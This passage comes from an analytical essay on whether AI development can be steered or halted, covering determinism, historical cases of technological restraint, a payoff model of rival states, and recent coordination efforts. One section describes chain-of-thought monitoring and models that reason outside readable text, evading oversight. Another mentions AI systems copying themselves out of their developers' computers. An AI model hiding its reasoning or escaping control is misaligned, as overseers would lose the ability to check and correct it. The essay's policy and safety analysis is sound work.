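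Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported solar power for years while it could not compete, and its price fell as production grew. Solar power fits Dafoe's category of a substitute, and the example suggests that he is too quick to doubt what early investment can do. Determinists can reply that they expect choice to be possible when there are many substitutes, as there already were in energy. In other cases, the path a technology took seems to have depended on who had influence. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electric motors instead of gas because the electricity industry swayed consumers decades ago.

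The determinists' argument has a bigger internal problem. Barnett and colleagues say that people can still choose whether to hasten automation, and they end by inviting engineers to join them in doing so. But if a company can hasten one technology and leave others alone, it can change the order in which they arrive. Barnett and colleagues may allow for this with the word "roughly", since swapping two inventions that come a few years apart doesn't change the broad course of history. The swap could still determine whether a safeguard exists when it is first needed. Determinists can therefore be right about the broad course of history and still leave room for everything that differential technological development tries to do.

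The two sides also disagree about what AI companies should build. Barnett and colleagues argue that tools for human workers will lose to systems that replace those workers, because a tool is limited by its user's time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Drago hopes that tools will stay competitive because they have more customers and so improve faster. He relied partly on the clumsiness of AI agents in 2025, and that part of his argument is weaker now. He admits that steering is hard, citing Dafoe's 2015 paper.

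The determinists also treat humanity's ability to make collective choices as fixed. In Dafoe's theory, technology constrains people most when competition is intense, so better agreements between rivals would loosen the constraint. Improving our ability to cooperate could therefore also make other kinds of steering easier. But it would have to improve soon, because institutions that take a century to build are little help with a technology that changes every few months.

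### Readable reasoning as a test

Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. People, or other AI systems, can read this "chain of thought" for signs that the model intends to misbehave. Dafoe co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which describes this as a useful but possibly fragile opportunity. He and his co-authors came from rival companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as universities and government. They acknowledged that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitoring.

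This is a good test of steering because one of Dafoe's doubts, whether we can foresee the consequences, hardly applies. If models write down less of their reasoning, monitors have less to read. His other condition is uncertain, because models with readable reasoning may not remain competitive.

Readability was partly a by-product of how developers built these models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that models of the standard design must use readable text as working memory when a task is hard enough. This protection weakens as models improve, because they can do more tasks without writing anything down. Developers can also remove it by changing the design.

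Both seem to be happening. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed press reports that the design of OpenAI's Astra model lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of text. Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found a broader decline. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, and that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind those findings, that some of this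 has happened faster than they expected.

So far the evidence favors the determinists. Experts from competing companies agreed on what was worth protecting, and within about a year it was eroding. But they had tried only the mildest kind of steering. The 2025 paper asked developers to consider the effect of their decisions, which a company can do and still go ahead. In May 2026, UK AISI forecast that oversight would probably erode "without effective intervention", which doesn't show that intervention would fail.

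Some people inside the industry still want to intervene. In "The case for reasoning transparency", published by the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers must strive to keep reasoning readable. Researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started the institute as a platform for essays, which according to its disclaimer are not Google's official view, so the essay does not commit the company to anything. Companies do sometimes put safety ahead of speed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training for that reason.

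Which kind of steering could work depends on why readability is declining. If the cause is a new design, a company can decline to use it, and a rule covering every developer would keep any of them from losing business by declining. If models instead become able to do more without writing anything down, there is no single design to reject, and developers would need other ways to monitor them. When keeping reasoning readable reduces performance only slightly, demand from customers who want to know why an agent made a mistake may be enough to preserve it. When it reduces performance a lot, a company that keeps it while its rivals don't would fall behind, like the economy that grows at 2 percent a year beside a rival growing at 12.

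## The case that AI development can be halted

Advocates of a halt want to stop every AI developer at once, temporarily or permanently, because a careful company would not fall behind if its rivals had to stop too. To make their case, they have to show that people can refuse a powerful technology and that those now building AI would have reason to refuse it.

### Technologies that people gave up

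*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has since collected about 160 candidate cases. He says many need much more analysis, and some will probably turn out not to be valid examples. The essay includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, but villagers there kept their guns. It also attributes the decline of early electric cars to petrol cars seeming more masculine, but the electric cars' short battery range is at least as good an explanation.

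A useful precedent for AI should involve a technology that offered a large advantage to whoever adopted it, which nuclear-powered aircraft did not. The United States spent about a billion dollars between 1946 and 1961 trying to build a bomber that could stay in the air for days. The shielding for the crew was extremely heavy, and a crash could have scattered radioactive material. By the time President Kennedy cancelled the project, ballistic missiles could do the job better.

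The Soviet Union's unbuilt computer network, OGAS, looks like a closer parallel to AI. Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist, proposed it in the 1960s as a way to run the planned economy, while the country was competing intensely with the United States. Ministries fought over who would control it, and the leadership never paid for the full network, but officials did not reject it as too dangerous. The country fell further behind in computing, which is roughly what Dafoe's theory would predict.

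Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that states can show restraint, because their military advantage was enormous. Maas counts 31 to 38 weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Some states that held back, such as South Korea, had American protection and came under American pressure. Argentina and Brazil had no such protector against each other. Both ran nuclear programmes outside international inspection, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites.

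This is better evidence than Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil acknowledge when they point to the many countries that did build the bomb. But it only concerns countries that were not leading powers. The leading powers all built nuclear weapons and kept them, and halting AI would require those leading its development to stop.

Maas also argues that the historical record makes technology look more inevitable than it was. People remember the weapons that armies used, while weapons that were never built get little mention, if they were documented at all. Historians who find such a case may conclude that the technology could never have worked, even if the people who dropped it were worried about the risk. This bias is real, but a list of refusals cannot correct it, because nobody has counted the comparable technologies that people adopted. Still, the list is a start on the test that Dafoe's two examples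 could not provide.

Maas is cautious about AI itself. Restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weak or missing for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues for a global halt, concedes that the closest precedents mostly involved technologies with modest short-term benefits.

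*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that few if any past technologies could have raised economic output tenfold, and that the nearest comparison may be the machinery of the Industrial Revolution, which spread even though England forbade skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machines. But England was using the machines itself while trying to keep them from others, so its failure is stronger evidence against export controls than against an agreement under which everybody stops. The paper also acknowledges that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, though probably not for several decades. Many supporters of a pause would settle for a much shorter delay.

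### Who gains from talk of inevitability

Advocates of a halt also object to how people talk about AI. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, argues that the belief that technology is unstoppable is partly self-fulfilling. If citizens think a technology is coming whatever they do, they ask how to adapt to it rather than whether they want it. Governments then leave the decisions to engineers and companies, and technology starts to outpace politics, which seems to confirm the belief. The belief also gives the people making the decisions the excuse that the constructivists wanted to take away.

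Dotson's main example is American farming. In the mid-twentieth century, powerful people used the word "agribusiness" to present large industrial farms as the next stage of progress, and farm policy moved towards supporting them. The example is suggestive, but machinery and cheap fertiliser were also pushing farms to grow. Showing that the word mattered would require comparing countries that had the same machines but talked about them differently.

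AI offers a more recent example. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped, and that nobody had a way to enforce an agreement. By September he was proposing a coordinated slowdown that would eventually include those countries. The two positions may be consistent, because he was now asking governments to help create the coordination he had found missing. But anyone who had treated the January essay as settling the matter would have given up on a slowdown that Amodei was promoting eight months later.

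The belief that somebody is bound to build AGI is also convenient for AI companies. It leaves only the question of who builds it, and each company can present itself as the responsible choice.

Dafoe replies that a "naive model of what's possible" harms reformers. His employer, Google DeepMind, benefits if people think a halt is hopeless, so readers have reason to check how he applies his theory to AI. But he published the theory about six years before he joined the company, and an argument can be right even if it suits the person making it. How far his reply answers Dotson's complaint depends on how much of the competitive pressure comes from what people believe. The example of two rival states below gives a partial answer.

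### Whether anyone agreed to the risk

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin told Dafoe that Pause AI's supporters feel a kind of fury that nobody has consulted the public as much as the risk warrants. People in Britain and the United States have had little say, and people elsewhere almost none. At a minimum, Wiblin said, these critics want Congress or Parliament to declare that the benefits exceed the risks before the work continues.

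Dafoe said that public concern deserves to be taken seriously, and called it partly a matter of education and partly of better governance. Many people worry mostly about jobs and other near-term effects, so he thinks companies should make sure AI delivers its benefits, and gave AlphaFold as an example. He described an idea from the 1960s or 1970s in which a representative group of citizens is paid to study a technology and advise on it, and said that newer assemblies continue this tradition. He also pointed to the press, non-profits, regulators and the government institutes that test AI. He therefore rejected the claim that companies are going ahead without any democratic involvement, and encouraged Pause AI to take part in the democratic process.

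In his answer, Dafoe explains how the public can be heard on AI development but not how it can refuse it, since a citizens' assembly only gives advice and a newspaper can't stop a training run. The benefits of AI don't remove the need for consent either, since a patient can refuse an operation that would probably help. None of the national institutions he listed gives a vote to someone in a country with no AI industry.

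However, the complaint about legitimacy is a reason to let the public decide, not a reason to halt AI development. Congress could vote to approve the work, which would give the critics the consent they want but leave the danger in place. If they wanted the agreement of everyone affected, a single country could block any technology with effects abroad.

The American government has since shown that it can halt or delay the release of AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and how officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. But the administration acted with few rules and little transparency, so these interventions did little to secure democratic consent.

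### When building endangers the builder

Dafoe's theory applies to technologies that give their adopters an advantage. Advocates of a halt reply that an AI system which escapes control gives no one an advantage, not even the state that built it.

A made-up example, not one of Dafoe's, shows how much this changes. Two rival states must each decide whether to build a very powerful AI system. If both halt, each gets 0. If only one builds, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both build, neither gains or loses anything relative to the other. But if either builds, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each state loses 100. The average payoffs for each state are as follows:

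| | The rival halts | The rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state halts | 0 | −10 − 100p |
| The state builds | 10 − 100p | −100p |

If the rival builds, the state does better by building too, because it faces the danger either way and avoids losing 10. If the rival halts, building is worth 10 − 100p, which is above 0 only if p is below 10 percent. Below that threshold, each state does better by building whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both halted. In that case, they could both halt only under an agreement that punished cheating.

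When p is above 10 percent, each state prefers to halt if the other does, so the problem becomes one of trust. Suppose a state thinks its rival will halt with probability q. Its average payoff is (1 − q)(−10 − 100p) if it halts and 10q − 100p if it builds, so halting is better when q is greater than 0.1/p. If p is 12 percent, the state has to be more than about 83 percent sure that its rival will halt. If p is 20 percent, it has to be more than 50 percent sure, and if p is 50 percent, more than 20 percent sure.

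Dotson's complaint is strongest when p is above 10 percent. A state that expects its rival to build may then build for that reason alone, so telling states that a race is inevitable can cause one. If p is below 10 percent, such talk makes no difference, because each state would build anyway.

The example leaves out some serious difficulties. It assumes that both states use the same p, but real governments disagree about the danger, and one that puts it at 3 percent will build even if a more worried government asks it to stop. There are also more than two developers. If each of five rivals independently has a 90 percent chance of halting, the chance that all five halt is only 59 percent.

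Dafoe's premises allow for a coordinated halt, as his remarks on global coordination imply. Competition selects arrangements that do better, so it selects against a technology that destroys whoever adopts it. But this selection normally works through failure, and a global catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it. States would have to act on foresight, through what Dafoe calls vicarious selection.

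### The growth a halt would give up

In the example, a mutual halt has no downside. Matthew Barnett, one of the three determinists from Mechanize, would dispute that. Pause advocates often say they favour technology in general, with AI as the single exception. Barnett replies that the exception will eventually cover nearly everything. In simple economic models, AI able to replace human labour would raise growth rates about tenfold. AI would then account for most new inventions and most improvements in living standards, so a pause today would be like a pause on electricity in 1880.

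To include this objection in the example, suppose that building also brings each state extra growth worth 30, whichever state builds. A lone builder now expects 40 − 100p, so each state prefers to halt alongside its rival only if p is above 40 percent, up from 10 percent. Anyone who expects very large benefits should therefore tolerate much more risk.

How much growth is lost to a halt depends on how long it lasts. A five-year pause would delay growth and lose only what would have come in those years, though that could include cures for people who will die waiting. Companies would also keep finding uses for existing AI systems. A catastrophe would end growth too, so a short delay that made a catastrophe much less likely could be worth it even to somebody who cared only about growth. For the delay to have that effect, safety researchers would have to use the time well, which is uncertain because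 some of their work needs the most capable models.

Barnett's deeper disagreement with pause advocates is that he expects most of the future's value to arise among digital people, and he doesn't think the end of the human species would end everything that matters. He would call a violent AI takeover a terrible tragedy, but in his view the catastrophe in the example would be less than a total loss.

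### How inspectors could check a halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes that governments first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical and legal ability to find dangerous AI projects anywhere and shut them down quickly. Governments could use it in an emergency, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's computers, and later to maintain a moratorium lasting years.

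Checking that a halt was being observed would depend largely on monitoring computing power. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and the largest data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and monitor how the big sites use them. They would find it harder to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary work on the same machines, and inspections could expose commercial and military secrets.

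At a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on training frontier models. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". That depends on how much inspectors would have to watch. Monitoring a few hundred large data centres would be intrusive for their owners but barely noticeable to anyone else. Hodak's description would be much more accurate if developers could train dangerous models on small groups of chips scattered around the world.

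*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a halt is becoming harder to carry out. Smaller countries are acquiring more chips, researchers keep publishing better ways to spread training over many sites, and companies are racing to automate AI research. Nobody knows how far these trends can go before a halt becomes impractical, and governments may not recognize that point until they have passed it.

This conflicts with a common argument for waiting to pause. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, natezsharpe opposes building AGI for now but does not support an immediate pause. Drawing on Carl Shulman, he argues that a pause achieves more the closer to AGI it happens, and that one that achieved little would make people less willing to try again. He suggests agreeing now on the warning signs that would trigger a pause. That only works if governments can still enforce a pause when the signs appear,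 so they would need to set up monitoring well in advance.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked for something similar in July 2026. Nolan reports that they wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "pace" AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Amodei and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Another July proposal, a report described in Axios' *First look* (2026), goes further and recommends a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, under which reaching superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

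### Where coordination stands

Demis Hassabis has supported slowing down under some conditions. In July 2026 he proposed an American-led standards body, modelled on the one that supervises Wall Street brokers. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reports that the body would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. When Amodei published his slowdown plan in September, Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported Hassabis as saying that the details needed work but the "direction is correct". Neither statement calls for a halt, but both are hard to reconcile with the view that Google DeepMind's leaders think AI's pace is beyond anyone's control.

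Amodei's plan includes a modest form of verification. Outside evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops to watch safety practices from inside the company. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this arrangement. Sam Altman of OpenAI supports "pacing" but says it does not mean stopping. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes a coordinated slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement.

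Governments have moved more slowly. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) lists the American government's reluctance, competition and geopolitics as obstacles. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Dafoe and Waqar Zaidi that treats those years as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. The review also repeats a warning that rivals will not think a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could see a halt that way if it were agreed while American companies are ahead.

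The United States and China are at least talking about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. The American treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's November report, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

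On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States and China did not sign. Neither did Google, although Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan two months earlier. An incident channel may help Washington and Beijing learn about accidents, but neither government has announced a way to check what the other is training.
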